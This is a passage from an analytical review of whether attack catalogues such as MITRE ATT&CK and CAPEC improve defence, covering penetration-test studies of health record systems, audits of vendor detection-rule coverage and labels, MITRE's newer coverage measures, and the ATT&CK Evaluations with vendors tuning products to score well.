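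Each method also found flaws that the other missed. In OpenMRS, the researchers compared both with two kinds of automated scanner. Only the scripted tests found 11 of their 37 flaws, and only the explorers found 157 of their 185. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams likewise found little overlap between methods and recommended combining systematic testing with automated analysis of the source code. Even several methods together missed flaws. In Tolven, the explorers had found nothing and the scripted tests had found only one failure to check input. But two students in a security class, using a mixture of tools and manual testing, found a cross-site scripting attack that worked in five input fields and a way to make the system unavailable.

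### The cost of writing a test plan

Exploratory testing looked faster on OpenMRS. Teams of students reported an average of 2.22 flaws per hour when exploring and 0.69 when using scripted tests, a statistically significant difference. But the students timed themselves, and different students often reported the same flaw. The researchers reduced the 484 exploratory reports to 185 distinct, confirmed flaws, or about one per hour over 186 hours of exploration. The main advantage of exploring may be that it found many more of the more severe flaws, 165 compared with 32 from the scripted tests, although these made up almost the same proportion of each total (185 and 37).

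A shared list could still make testing more efficient, as the figures for OpenEMR show. The plan for the 137 scripted tests took about 60 hours to develop, including work on the method itself, and running the tests took six to eight hours per system. Austin counted the full 60 hours against each system and calculated 0.94 flaws per hour for OpenEMR, compared with 0.40 for exploration. For a tester who is given the finished plan, however, 63 flaws in about seven hours is nine per hour. On Tolven, where the tests found fewer flaws, the rate would be about five per hour.

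A public catalogue lets many teams use a test plan that only has to be written once. This helps even if experts could have found the same flaws by themselves, and it helps most the first time a team tests a system. Once the developers have fixed the flaws on the list, running the same tests again mainly checks that old mistakes haven't returned, while a new tester exploring the system may still find other flaws.

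### Certification scripts and scanner labels

Austin also examined the security checklist of the Certification Commission for Health Information Technology, one of the bodies authorized to certify electronic record systems. From 2009, US law offered healthcare providers payments for using certified systems. The commission checked its 46 security criteria with 60 test scripts and another 52 items for which developers only had to supply supporting documents. The tests mostly concerned features such as passwords and encryption.

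Austin's team used an automated tool that analyzes source code to find and confirm 440 flaws in OpenEMR that the certification scripts would not have detected. A second tool, which attacks the running program, found 130 such flaws, 61 of which the first tool had also found. The team then attacked a commercial system by hand and exploited six cross-site scripting flaws, some of which let them take over other users' sessions. A product could have had every security feature required for certification and still have been open to common attacks.

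Austin proposed adding misuse cases to the list, which are short descriptions of what an attacker might try, such as a patient attempting to change another patient's details. The proposal is close to the original argument for CAPEC. The certification scripts are therefore evidence against a list of security features and some support for a list of attacks. Austin did not test whether developers who used misuse cases would produce safer systems.

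The labels in a list of attacks can mislead people who rely on them. One scanner in the OpenMRS study raised 2,537 alerts labeled as path traversal, an attack that tricks a program into opening files outside the permitted folder. When Elder and colleagues checked them, 2,484 were false alarms and the other 53 pointed to flaws other than path traversal. A buyer comparing products by the CWE entries they cover would still have credited this scanner with detecting path traversal. The researchers used the default rules and suggest that adapting them to OpenMRS might have improved the results.

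### From better analysis to fewer break-ins

All these experiments measured the quality of people's work. The EMFASE raters judged written assessments, and nobody tested the recommended controls by attacking a tower that used them. The penetration tests come closer to measuring security, because the testers found flaws in working software. But finding a flaw reduces harm only if the developers fix it and an attacker would otherwise have used it. OpenMRS's developers, for instance, considered error messages that revealed source code a low priority, because the code was already public.

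An experiment that counted break-ins would have to be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of organizations suffer a serious break-in each year and that a catalogue would reduce this to 4%. That one-fifth reduction would be a considerable success. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 6,700 organizations with the catalogue and 6,700 without it for a year. The EMFASE comparison that favored catalogues had four people in one group and five in the other.

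## Audits of what detection rules cover

Researchers may never run an experiment large enough to count break-ins, but anyone who can read a security product's detection rules can audit what they look for. An audit can show how much of ATT&CK the rules are labeled as covering, how strong those rules are, and whether different vendors use the same label for the same thing.

Virkud and colleagues carried out the most thorough audit, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. In October 2022 they collected the rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, and one public collection, Sigma. Carbon Black watches individual computers, or endpoints. Splunk and Elastic gather logs from across a company's systems and search them in one place. Sigma's rules come from hundreds of contributors, and some commercial products draw on them.

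The researchers left out rules without an ATT&CK label and commercial rules that the vendors had retired or not finished. They compared the rest with version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 191 techniques under 14 tactics. They ignored sub-techniques because the vendors rarely labeled their rules in that much detail.

They chose these products because most other vendors keep their rules secret, even from customers. The sample may therefore be unusual, although the three commercial products run on millions of machines.

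### Half of the catalogue, or a quarter

The vendors also score their rules so that analysts know which alerts to look at first. Virkud and colleagues used those scores to recalculate technique coverage without the lower-scoring rules.

| Rule set | Labeled rules | Techniques with at least one rule | Technique coverage | Counting only rules scored medium or above | Counting only rules scored high or above |
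|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black (severity score) | 867 | 105 | 55% | 52% | 46% |
| Splunk (risk score) | 911 | 100 | 52% | 43% | 25% |
| Elastic (risk score) | 473 | 92 | 48% | 42% | 26% |
| Sigma (criticality level) | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | 74% | 62% |

Vendors have a financial reason to raise these numbers. Of the 19 vendors that cited ATT&CK in their advertising, 12 were promoting their results in the ATT&CK Evaluations, which test products with imitated attacks. The three commercial vendors still had no rules for about half of the catalogue. This is some evidence against the multitask model's most extreme prediction, that workers drop everything that doesn't raise the measured score.

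The drop to about 25% shows that many techniques had only rules that the vendors rated as less important. For example, one Splunk rule reports any use of curl or wget, two common programs for downloading files. Splunk gives the rule a confidence of 10 and a risk score of 1, both out of 100, but it still counts toward coverage of Ingress Tool Transfer, the technique of bringing tools into a victim's network.

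The size of the drop depends on which score the researchers filtered by, however. Carbon Black had no risk scores, and filtering by severity reduced its coverage only to 46%. Filtering Splunk's rules by confidence, the likelihood that an alert points to a real attack, also reduced coverage only to 46%. A high risk score is harder to reach because it combines confidence with severity. If a vendor multiplied the two, a rule rated 80 out of 100 on both would get a risk score of 64, which counts as medium.

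A rule with a low score can still be useful. A download by itself means little, but a download followed by a new administrator account and a burst of outgoing traffic might justify an investigation. The audit doesn't show whether a vendor wrote a weak rule to provide this kind of context or to fill a gap in its coverage.

Technique coverage also doesn't show how many rules detect each technique. Carbon Black had 142 rules for the misuse of trusted Windows programs to run malicious code, about 16% of its total. But in each commercial product, more than half of the covered techniques had five rules or fewer, and around 20 had only one. A single rule can also count toward several techniques. One Splunk rule, which looks for PowerShell starting in ways common among intruders moving between machines, has six technique labels.

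The products tended to concentrate on the same techniques. Virkud and colleagues ranked the techniques by their share of each product's rules, then compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Each pair of products scored between 0.63 and 0.74. The vendors may have similar priorities because they used ATT&CK, but they also study the same intrusions and can read one another's published rules. Separating these explanations would require rules from similar vendors who didn't use ATT&CK, which the audit didn't have.

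### Techniques that no commercial product covered

Together the three commercial products covered 138 techniques, or 72%. Three researchers read MITRE's description and detection advice for each of the other 53 to find out why they had no rules. They assigned each technique one or more reasons, then discussed their choices until they agreed.

| Likely reason for the missing rule | Techniques | Example |
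|---|---|---|
| Known detection methods work badly | 21 | Malware that runs only if it finds the conditions it expects |
| The activity is on infrastructure other than endpoints | 13 | Taking over servers for use in later attacks |
| Detection depends on the customer's own applications | 9 | Stealing an application's access token |
| MITRE's advice is too vague | 9 | Copying data from a store of network settings |
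| The activity is on someone else's systems | 8 | Researching a company on social media |

Smaller groups of skipped techniques involved hardware, removable media, human behavior and tracing long chains of events. The researchers found no reason why the vendors skipped two techniques. They judged the reasons from MITRE's text and did not ask the vendors. But in 14 of the 21 cases of poor detection methods, MITRE's entry warned that detection was difficult.

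A target of 100% coverage therefore makes little sense for an endpoint product. Rules running on a company's laptops can't detect a stranger reading about the company on social media. Where detection is possible but unreliable, a vendor could add coverage only with rules that raise many false alarms.

Some of the gaps were a matter of choice, though, since Sigma's contributors had written rules for several techniques that the commercial products did not cover. Adding Sigma raised the combined coverage of command and control, the tactic of communicating with machines the attacker has taken over, from 11 to 15 of its 16 techniques. These extra rules may be weaker, because a public collection doesn't necessarily check every contribution the same way.

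The reasons may have changed too, because in October 2025 MITRE replaced the detection advice inside technique entries with separate detection strategies and analytics. More specific advice might help with the nine techniques where the old text was too vague, but it can't help defenders detect an attacker's research on social media, which doesn't take place on the victim's computers.

Consultants use comparisons like these to recommend buying a second product that covers ATT&CK techniques the first one misses. For the impact tactic, which includes destroying data and disrupting systems, the three products together covered 12 of 13 techniques, but only one technique had rules in all three. This suggests that a customer of any one product would gain a lot by adding another, provided the vendors label similar rules in the same way.

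### Different labels for the same threat

Virkud and colleagues tested that assumption by looking for rules whose descriptions named a specific threat, such as a piece of malware, a hacking group or a known software flaw. They searched for almost 4,000 names from ATT&CK and a malware library, extracted more names automatically, and checked the matches by hand. They found 37 cases in which rule descriptions from at least two of the commercial products named the same threat.

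For 19 of those 37 threats, no two products shared any technique labels. The labels matched completely for only one threat. Overall, the products shared 37 of 296 technique labels, or 12.5%. For the nine threats that appeared in all three products, all three shared only 4 of 141 labels.

These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement about labels, because two vendors may have written rules for different parts of a hacking group's behavior. The three products had 14 technique labels between them for the group FIN7 and shared none, but some of those differences could be accurate. Cases where the rules look for the same behavior are better evidence of disagreement.

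One is CVE-2021-4034, a flaw in pkexec, a Linux program that lets authorized users run commands with another user's rights. An ordinary user can exploit the flaw to take full control of the machine. Each product had a rule for it, with these labels:

| Product | Technique label | Why the label is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | T1548, Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism | pkexec exists to control who gets higher rights, and the attacker abuses it |
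| Splunk | T1068, Exploitation for Privilege Escalation | The attacker exploits a software flaw to get higher rights |
| Elastic | T1068, and also T1574, Hijack Execution Flow | The attacker also makes pkexec run code that it shouldn't |

All these labels are defensible, and MITRE's descriptions of T1548 and T1068 are hard to tell apart in this case. But if an incident report lists an attack on pkexec under T1068, a Carbon Black customer who searches for rules with that number won't find the one written for this flaw. A consultant comparing the three products might wrongly conclude that Carbon Black doesn't cover the flaw, and recommend buying a second product to cover it.

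The researchers found a still closer match among rules for Meterpreter, a tool that gives an attacker remote control of a machine. Splunk's example command would set off the corresponding rule in all three products. Carbon Black and Elastic label their rules with the technique Access Token Manipulation (misusing the credentials attached to a running program), but Splunk labels its rule with two other techniques, one for command-line tools and one for system processes.

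Different labels can also suggest different motives. Elastic and Splunk have nearly identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses, except that Splunk's rule includes one more command option. Elastic labels its rule as command and control, while Splunk labels its rule as exfiltration, the theft of data. After the same event, an analyst using Elastic might look for a remotely controlled machine, while one using Splunk might look for stolen data.

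Even a single vendor can label its rules inconsistently. Carbon Black had two rules for the NotPetya malware, both of which looked for programs started by LSASS, the Windows login process. Any event that set off the narrower rule also set off the broader one, but only the broader rule was labeled as password theft.

A shared catalogue is supposed to let people find related rules without working out whether two descriptions mean the same thing. In these cases, they would still have to read the rules.

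### Replies from MITRE, a vendor and a risk firm

Virkud and colleagues discussed their results with staff from MITRE, from one of the vendors, and from a large company that assesses cyber risk. These were private conversations with a few insiders, so they don't establish how common those views were.

MITRE staff had already seen people misunderstand ATT&CK, most often by treating it as a complete list of attacks. MITRE adds only behavior that people have verified repeatedly, so the catalogue can lag behind new methods. MITRE's guidance also warns users not to assume a technique is fully covered once they can detect it, because attackers may have many other ways of carrying it out.

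One MITRE employee argued that inconsistent labels might not be a problem and could even be good. Virkud and colleagues partly agreed. An experienced analyst trying to understand an alert can work with any reasonable label, and a second label may add information the first one lacks. But someone who counts labels to measure protection gets a number that depends on each vendor's labeling habits. This distinction seems right, though the nslookup example suggests that varied labels can sometimes make alerts harder to explain too.

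The vendor's staff welcomed the study. They already knew that pursuing ATT&CK coverage could conflict with effective monitoring, and the marketing staff hoped the findings would counter the emphasis on coverage in industry product reports. A vendor may know that coverage is a poor measure and still advertise it, because it would lose sales if competitors published higher numbers.

The risk company said that some customers chose products by their advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". The company's staff thought ATT&CK was useful for explaining incidents but not for predicting them. One said that addressing every technique mattered less than combining rules with the detection of unusual behavior and checking that products were set up correctly. A 2020 survey found that many security professionals used ATT&CK to judge their products, so these customers were probably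 not unusual.

Virkud and colleagues mostly blamed how vendors, consultants and buyers use ATT&CK rather than the catalogue itself, but they urged MITRE to explain more fully what its labels can't be used to measure. They also considered measuring coverage by procedure, since both detection rules and real attackers work at that level. But ATT&CK records only verified procedures and was never meant to list them all, so covering every listed procedure would still leave unknown gaps.

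### MITRE's measures of implementation coverage and detection quality

MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) lists how many rules four public collections, including Sigma, Elastic and Splunk, had for each technique and sub-technique. In September 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released more demanding measures than these counts as part of Summiting the Pyramid, its project for grading detection rules.

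The new release counts implementations, the distinct ways of carrying out a technique. For example, ATT&CK has a single label, T1053.005, for scheduling a task on Windows, which intruders do to keep their own programs running. Feffer counts using PowerShell and changing the registry directly as separate implementations, so a rule that can detect only one of them gets partial credit.

If the Center lists eight implementations of a technique and a company's rules can detect two of them, the company has 2/8 implementation coverage. A chart of technique coverage would mark the technique green both for this company and for one with 7/8 coverage.

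A second measure, detection quality, has two parts. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or manipulate the signal a rule detects. Precision is how well that signal separates malicious from ordinary activity.

SpecterOps' *Why a Single Test Case is Insufficient* (2024) compares two public Sigma rules, one tied to details of a particular tool and the other to the tool's behavior. Both rules might detect that tool, so testing with it alone can't show the difference. The tester also needs an attack that does the same thing in another way.

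The Center automates the measurement in several steps:

1. It takes descriptions of attacks from ATT&CK and from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests. A language model breaks them down into distinct implementations and the actions each one requires on the system.
2. It records which fields in two kinds of Windows log can reveal those actions.
3. It gives each of these fields standard scores for robustness and precision.
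4. A program called the Detection Coverage Calculator reads a company's rules in Sigma format, works out which fields they use, and calculates implementation coverage and detection quality.

The new release addresses several of Virkud and colleagues' criticisms. A company can no longer raise its score by adding ATT&CK labels to rules that detect nothing new, and a rule that matches a file name gets less credit than one that matches behavior the attacker can't easily change. The earlier *Summiting The Pyramid v2.0.0* separated signals common to a whole technique from those specific to some implementations. The new release also counts how many implementations the rules miss.

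Their objection to procedure coverage still applies. The denominator includes only the implementations in the Center's catalogue. If the Center discovers a ninth way to create a scheduled task, a company with 8/8 coverage may drop to 8/9 without any change in its defenses. The result also depends on how finely the language model divides the methods. If it splits one method into three, the split adds two detections for a company whose rules detect that method and two misses for a company whose rules don't.

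The standard precision scores are also estimates, which can be calculated without counting false alarms on the customer's network. A rule that flags PowerShell could be useful in an accounting office, where PowerShell might be rare, but raise an unbearable number of false alarms in a software company that uses it constantly.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense tried the measures on 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs. The Center's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* concludes that ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or how good the rules' coverage is. Virkud and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion by comparing labels. The Center's agreement carries some weight because it is part of MITRE, which maintains the catalogue. But the Center is also promoting its own alternative, and the case study measures rules against the Center's model of attacks, not real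 intruders.

In a follow-up, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense applied the approach to the behavior of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. It found that high technique coverage could hide gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in robustness and precision. The group is a hard test because it often uses ordinary software. MITRE ATT&CK's *Volt Typhoon* records that it has used PowerShell to explore networks and 7-Zip to compress a copy of ntds.dit, the database where a Windows network stores its users' password data. Administrators have legitimate uses for both programs, so a rule that simply reports their use would cover the techniques but be of little use to analysts.

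### From a written rule to a stopped intrusion

Audits of vendors' rules don't show which rules customers run, because customers can switch off a noisy rule or may lack the log it needs. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* describes a study by the security company CardinalOps of the central log-searching systems that companies were using. On average, these systems had rules for about a fifth of ATT&CK techniques, compared with about half in the vendors' own rule sets. CardinalOps sells help with this problem, and the two studies may have counted techniques differently, but some gap between the rules vendors offer and the rules customers run is to be expected.

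CardinalOps also found that an average of 13% of rules could never raise an alert, because of faults such as badly configured data sources or missing log fields. As a rough illustration, if a product has only one rule for each of 20 techniques and 13% of those rules don't work, two or three techniques will look covered when they aren't. SANS, a security training organization, gives the example of an analyst who searched web traffic logs for file hashes. The software ran normally, but the search could never find anything because those logs don't record file hashes.

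A more recent audit suggests that broken rules are only part of the problem. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports on research into 14,652 detections, which found that 47% needed fixing and that one in three relevant ATT&CK techniques had coverage gaps. The second figure isn't directly comparable with missing four-fifths of the catalogue, because it counts only relevant techniques. Leaving out techniques that can't affect a company is sensible, but the company can also raise its score by deciding that a difficult technique isn't relevant.

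A working rule helps only if someone notices the alert. None of these audits recorded how many alerts analysts received or how many they opened. Splunk's rule for curl and wget could work as written and still produce so many alerts that analysts miss a more important one. Two companies with identical rules could have very different protection if only one has enough staff to investigate.

Rule counts can also understate a product's protection. Virkud and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the threats named in the commercial rules appeared in only one product's rules, but they warned against treating the other products as vulnerable. A general rule may catch malware it doesn't name, and some products also look for unusual behavior without a written rule for each technique.

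Stopping an intruder comes after detection. Endpoint products can sometimes isolate a file or end a malicious process automatically, but in other cases an analyst has to read the alert, decide that it's real and disconnect the machine. Technique coverage doesn't measure how long this takes. A rule for data theft counts the same whether its alert arrives before the files leave the network or a day after.

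## Emulated attacks on security products

Since 2018, MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations have tested commercial security products by imitating known attackers. These tests show how a product performs during an attack, which reading its rules can't show. The main series, Enterprise, mostly tests endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor individual computers. Vendors take part voluntarily.

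### How a round works

MITRE chooses one or more real attacker groups and announces them in advance. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how three teams then prepare. One team studies public reports and malware samples to work out how the attackers operate. A second builds a mock company network and writes tools that imitate the attackers' own. A third works out what a defender should be able to detect and which data would reveal it. Vendors then install their products, and MITRE carries out the same attack against each one.

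In 2022 MITRE imitated two hacking groups, Wizard Spider and Sandworm. In one scenario, the victim opened an emailed Word document. A small program inside it downloaded malware, which contacted the attacker's server and changed the Windows registry to survive a restart. The malware then listed the running programs and fetched a second tool to search Outlook for passwords. MITRE divides such an attack into small steps, labels each with an ATT&CK technique, and records what the security product showed.

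| Result for a step | What the product showed |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Telemetry | A record of the event, with no sign that it was malicious |
| General | An alert that something malicious had happened |
| Tactic | An alert that also gave the attacker's goal |
| Technique | An alert that gave both the goal and the method |

MITRE does not let the products interfere with the attack during this detection test. It tests blocking in a separate protection test, where it records the step at which each product blocks the attack.

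Vendors also have a day after the first detection run to change their products and try again. They can add detection rules, collect more data or change what analysts see on the screen, according to *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, an article by the technology advisory firm Forrester. MITRE marks detections that depended on such changes and detections that came late.

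Accounts differ on how much the vendors know beforehand. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluations "a kind of open-book test". But CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* says vendors had no prior knowledge in the first run in 2024. Both accounts may be right if vendors know which group to expect but not the exact steps. A vendor can still read the same public reports on the group as MITRE and prepare for most of what they describe.

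MITRE does not rank the products it tests. *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, from MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE offshoot that used to run the tests, describes them as a collaboration with each vendor, without "scores, rankings, or ratings". There is also a good technical reason not to rank the products. As Forrester points out, a step in a test may be as ordinary as opening a Unix command line. A product that only logs the event may serve its users better than one that raises an alert, although the alert gets the higher category.

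Vendors compute their own scores from MITRE's evaluations. After the 2020 round, CrowdStrike advertised 100% detection across all 20 steps of the attack. But *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that those 20 steps contained 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product had missed 22 of these and raised no alarm for 88 of the other 152. The 100% claim holds only if detecting part of a step counts as detecting all of it. In 2023 three vendors claimed 100%, but two of them counted steps that their products had only logged, according to Techzine.

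### Reconstructing whole attacks, 2018–2022

Shen and colleagues reanalyzed the first four rounds, which covered 37 vendors and about 16,400 detections. MITRE reports each small step separately, but an analyst also needs to see how the steps fit together, so they redrew the 2022 attacks as graphs. They left out steps that only describe a feature of the attack, such as an encrypted connection. They linked two of the remaining steps if the first started the program that carried out the second, or wrote a file that the second read.

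For each product, the researchers kept only the attack steps it had recorded, then counted the connected pieces those steps formed. The attack involved six computers, one of which ran Linux, so a complete record should have six pieces, or five if the product didn't support Linux. Cisco's record had 10 pieces and Rapid7's had 13, because they lacked steps that connected other steps. For 25 of the 30 products, the recorded steps were connected as they should be. But the researchers drew the links themselves, so an analyst using one of these products might still have had to piece the attack together by hand.

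The products were less consistent at blocking attacks. Of the 22 vendors in the 2022 protection tests, 21 blocked the attack that began with the Word document, and 19 had done so by the time the malware was running. Only 12 blocked a two-step attack that copied data from the disk and the registry. On Linux, nine of 17 blocked an attack similar to ones most products had stopped on Windows.

The two-step test used part of a longer attack from the detection test. Shen and colleagues argue that products need to connect several steps to have enough evidence to block anything, and that splitting up the attack removed this context. But the steps also looked like an administrator's normal work, which would make them hard to block in any setting.

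The researchers found that products recorded more steps and raised more informative alerts over the years. They measured analytic coverage as the share of recorded steps that led to an alert. Its average across techniques rose from 69.8% in 2020 to 85.5% in 2022. Because the measure ignores steps that the product never recorded, a product can score well while recording few steps. FireEye's product, for example, recorded 78.2% of the steps in 2020 and raised alerts for 90.3% of those, or about 71% of all the steps.

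To give credit for detail, they also calculated a confidence score:

confidence = (4 × technique + 3 × tactic + 2 × general + telemetry) / (4 × steps recorded)

Each word in the numerator stands for the number of steps with that result. A product that only logged events would score 25%, and one that named the technique every time would score 100%. The median score across techniques rose from 50% in 2019 to 72% in 2020 and 88% in 2022. The researchers chose the weights by intuition. They also found that detections came to depend less on delays and mid-test changes, which makes it less likely that the gains came from adjustments during the test.

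The technique Archive Collected Data, in which an intruder packs up files before stealing them, did not fit the trend. Every product recorded it in 2020, but only one in 30 did two years later. The label covers many ways of packing files, and the attackers in the two rounds used different ones, which probably explains most of the drop. Shen and colleagues concluded that a technique is too coarse a unit for measuring coverage and suggested counting implementations, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since started to do.

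The upward trend is also harder to interpret because each round tests different procedures and MITRE changed its categories and its way of counting. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, warned that the evaluations are not a benchmark for tracking progress from year to year.

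### Fewer vendors and higher scores

Participation grew from 12 vendors in 2018 to 30 in 2022, then fell sharply. Techzine gives these figures for the later rounds:

| Round | Vendors | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | Average of about 75% |
| 2023 | 29 | Average of about 73% |
| 2024 | 19 | A few high scores, but two-thirds of vendors below 50% |
| 2025 | 11 | Average of almost 100% |

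A product can get a perfect result in one round without covering the whole catalogue. The 2022 round used 46 techniques, so a product could detect all of them and still have no rules for about half of ATT&CK, which is the gap Virkud and colleagues found in three commercial products.

Techzine attributes the high average in 2025 partly to the departure of weaker vendors, but the lists of participants suggest that this can't fully explain it. Of the 19 vendors MITRE named in 2024, eight returned in 2025, and three others joined them. If two-thirds of the 19 scored below 50% in 2024, only six or seven scored higher. One of those was presumably Palo Alto Networks, which claimed 100% in both 2023 and 2024 and then left. So at least two of the eight returning vendors had probably scored below 50% in 2024, and they must have done much better in 2025 for the average to be so high. Either their products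 improved, they prepared better, or the new test suited them.

### Background noise and unrealistic settings

In 2024 MITRE added harmless activity to the network, began counting false alarms, and published the number of alerts each product raised. According to Forrester, some vendors had previously set their products to alert on nearly everything, which made their detection results look better.

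The new figures showed how noisy some products were. William Booth, who ran the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors detected 100% of the attack but had a false-positive rate of 90%. Suppose this means that nine in ten harmless actions raised an alert, and that one action in 100 was malicious. Only about 1.1% of the alerts would be for malicious actions, barely more than the 1% an analyst would find by picking actions at random.

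Forrester later found that one vendor's product had raised more than a million alerts in three scenarios. The number of high- or critical-severity alerts ranged from under ten to over 5,000, depending on the vendor. Forrester also estimated the cost of storing the alerts if the LockBit ransomware hit 10,000 computers. Its figures imply between two and about 157,000 alerts per computer, depending on the product.

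ThreatDown, a vendor that raised 504 alerts, compared its count with an average of 60,520 for all 19 participants. That average was misleading, because one vendor raised more than a million of the roughly 1.15 million alerts in total. The other 18 averaged about 8,000 at most.

Techzine reports that vendors had chosen settings to match MITRE's criteria, and that some turned every kind of noise into an alert. No security team could work with such settings. This is a case of Goodhart's law, since the vendors raised the measured score by making the product worse to use. MITRE's design also had faults. Some results depended on success at an earlier stage, so a product could fail twice because of one missed alert.

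MITRE went further in 2025 with a protection test that contained only harmless activity. Three of the 11 vendors (Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos) still blocked something, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. MITRE dropped another test, on tampering with login systems, because the attack was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. The 2025 products were also difficult to compare. Trend Micro entered a combination of endpoint, network and cloud tools, while Cyberani entered products that were part of a managed service.

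### The withdrawals and MITRE's response

Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would skip that year's round, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did the same in September. All three said they wanted to focus on developing their products. Clancy told Infosecurity Magazine that taking part required a lot of staff time, that MITRE may have made the test too hard, and that its annual forum for planning the test with vendors had lapsed. A product manager at another vendor pointed to the new alert counts and the addition of cloud systems. A company that expected a poor result might also say it needed to focus on its products, so we can't tell from the public statements why the three left.

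Some critics thought the evaluations had become mainly a source of publicity. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called them "vendor theater". CrowdStrike nevertheless took part in 2025 and then advertised 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives (CrowdStrike, 2025).

MITRE promised to revive the vendor forum for 2026. In February 2026 it also set up an advisory council for the whole ATT&CK program, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). In May, Field Effect (2026) announced that it would enter the 2026 evaluations with its managed detection service, in which its analysts monitor customers' networks. No results from a 2026 Enterprise round appear to have come out by early December.

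Several vendors, including CrowdStrike, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, have meanwhile joined a rival test called PIVOT, run by the British company SE Labs. At least one of the companies that left MITRE's test is therefore still willing to undergo outside testing. PIVOT's testers imitate known attack groups and follow each attack to the end, to distinguish products that stop an intruder from those that raise an alert while the intruder carries on. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027, after analysts from Gartner and Forrester have examined the evidence. It ran a private pilot with many of these vendors, so they have had some practice as well.

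Another rival, AV-Comparatives, also tests how products respond to harmless administrative work. Its *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) names only the nine products that earned certification, so buyers can't tell whether an unlisted product failed or never entered.

### Better products or better preparation

Rising scores could mean that the products improved or that vendors became better at preparing for the test. These explanations overlap because preparing for the test can also improve the product. Clancy described the evaluations as a chance for vendors to upgrade their products before the test and after the results. Customers are better protected, at least against the announced group, if a vendor writes a rule to detect that group and ships it to them, but they gain nothing from a setting that the vendor turns on for the test and would never recommend to them.

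The best evidence that products improved comes from a 2022 test in which MITRE did not tell the defenders which group it would imitate or what to expect. Over five days, 16 managed security services defended against an imitation of OilRig, a group linked to Iran. CrowdStrike reported 75 of the 76 events, according to VentureBeat. Preparation for a particular group can't explain that result. But CrowdStrike's result was the best of the 16, the analysts knew that a test was under way, and the result depended on their skill as well as the software.

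The results up to 2022 probably reflect some real improvement, since products recorded more of each attack and depended less on changes during the test. But MITRE published no false-alarm counts for those years, as Shen and colleagues point out, so part of the rise in alerts may have come from products raising more false alarms. The scores since 2024 are weaker evidence of progress because vendors tuned their settings to the test, more than half of the 2024 participants left, and an average near 100% makes it hard to tell good products from very good ones.

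Even a real improvement would not be entirely due to ATT&CK, because MITRE could have replayed an intrusion from an incident report without numbering the techniques. The catalogue did give vendors and buyers common labels for the results, and Clancy says earlier product tests each had their own process and scoring.

Testing the same version of a product against one announced group and one unannounced group could separate preparation from improvement. If the two attacks were equally difficult, any gap between the scores would show how much preparation helped. Given the results for Archive Collected Data, the unannounced attack should use familiar techniques in new ways.

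The testers should also keep the product's settings unchanged throughout the test. They could buy the product as a customer would and install it following the vendor's standard advice. Field Effect says that it enters the evaluations without adjustments for the scenario, but buyers currently cannot check such statements. Running the product with the same settings for a few weeks on a network with no attack would give a realistic count of false alarms.

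The most useful data would come from customers' own networks. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, August 2026) describes two exercises in which CISA's red teams gained domain-level control, meaning control over a network's central system of accounts, at both organizations. Only one organization's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two cases are too few to judge any product, and the result may have depended more on the staff than on the software. With several hundred such exercises, researchers could check whether products that did well in MITRE's tests also caught more intruders, after allowing for the size and skill of each security team.

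## Incident, insurance and weakness records

Nobody appears to have published a study showing that organizations that use ATT&CK or CAPEC have fewer break-ins, smaller losses or faster detection than similar organizations that don't. Such a study would be the most direct evidence that attack catalogues improve defense.

Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward*, reviewed 417 peer-reviewed papers. They write that ATT&CK improves response times and limits the impact of breaches, but the tests they describe measured neither. Researchers mostly checked how accurately a program could label attacks or detect them in a laboratory, and some asked experts for their opinions. One team used 207 real incidents from a public database, but only to check a scheme for classifying privacy breaches. An earlier review, *SoK: The MITRE ATT&CK Framework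 in Research and Practice* (2023), describes similar evaluations and lists measuring cyber risk among the unsolved problems.

The closest thing to a direct claim comes from AttackIQ, a vendor of software for testing defenses against simulated attacks. O'Brien (2022), in *IDC Study Finds Organizations Using AttackIQ Significantly Reduced Risk*, announced that the company's customers had reduced the risk and cost of breaches. AttackIQ was promoting its own product, and even a sound result would show the value of regular testing, not of a list of attacks.

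The next best evidence concerns security controls, the protective measures an organization has in place, such as patching software promptly. A catalogue might lead an organization to adopt a control that works, but the organization may also adopt it without using a catalogue. So if organizations with that control suffer less harm, this is evidence that the control works but doesn't show that catalogues helped.

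### Security controls and insurance claims

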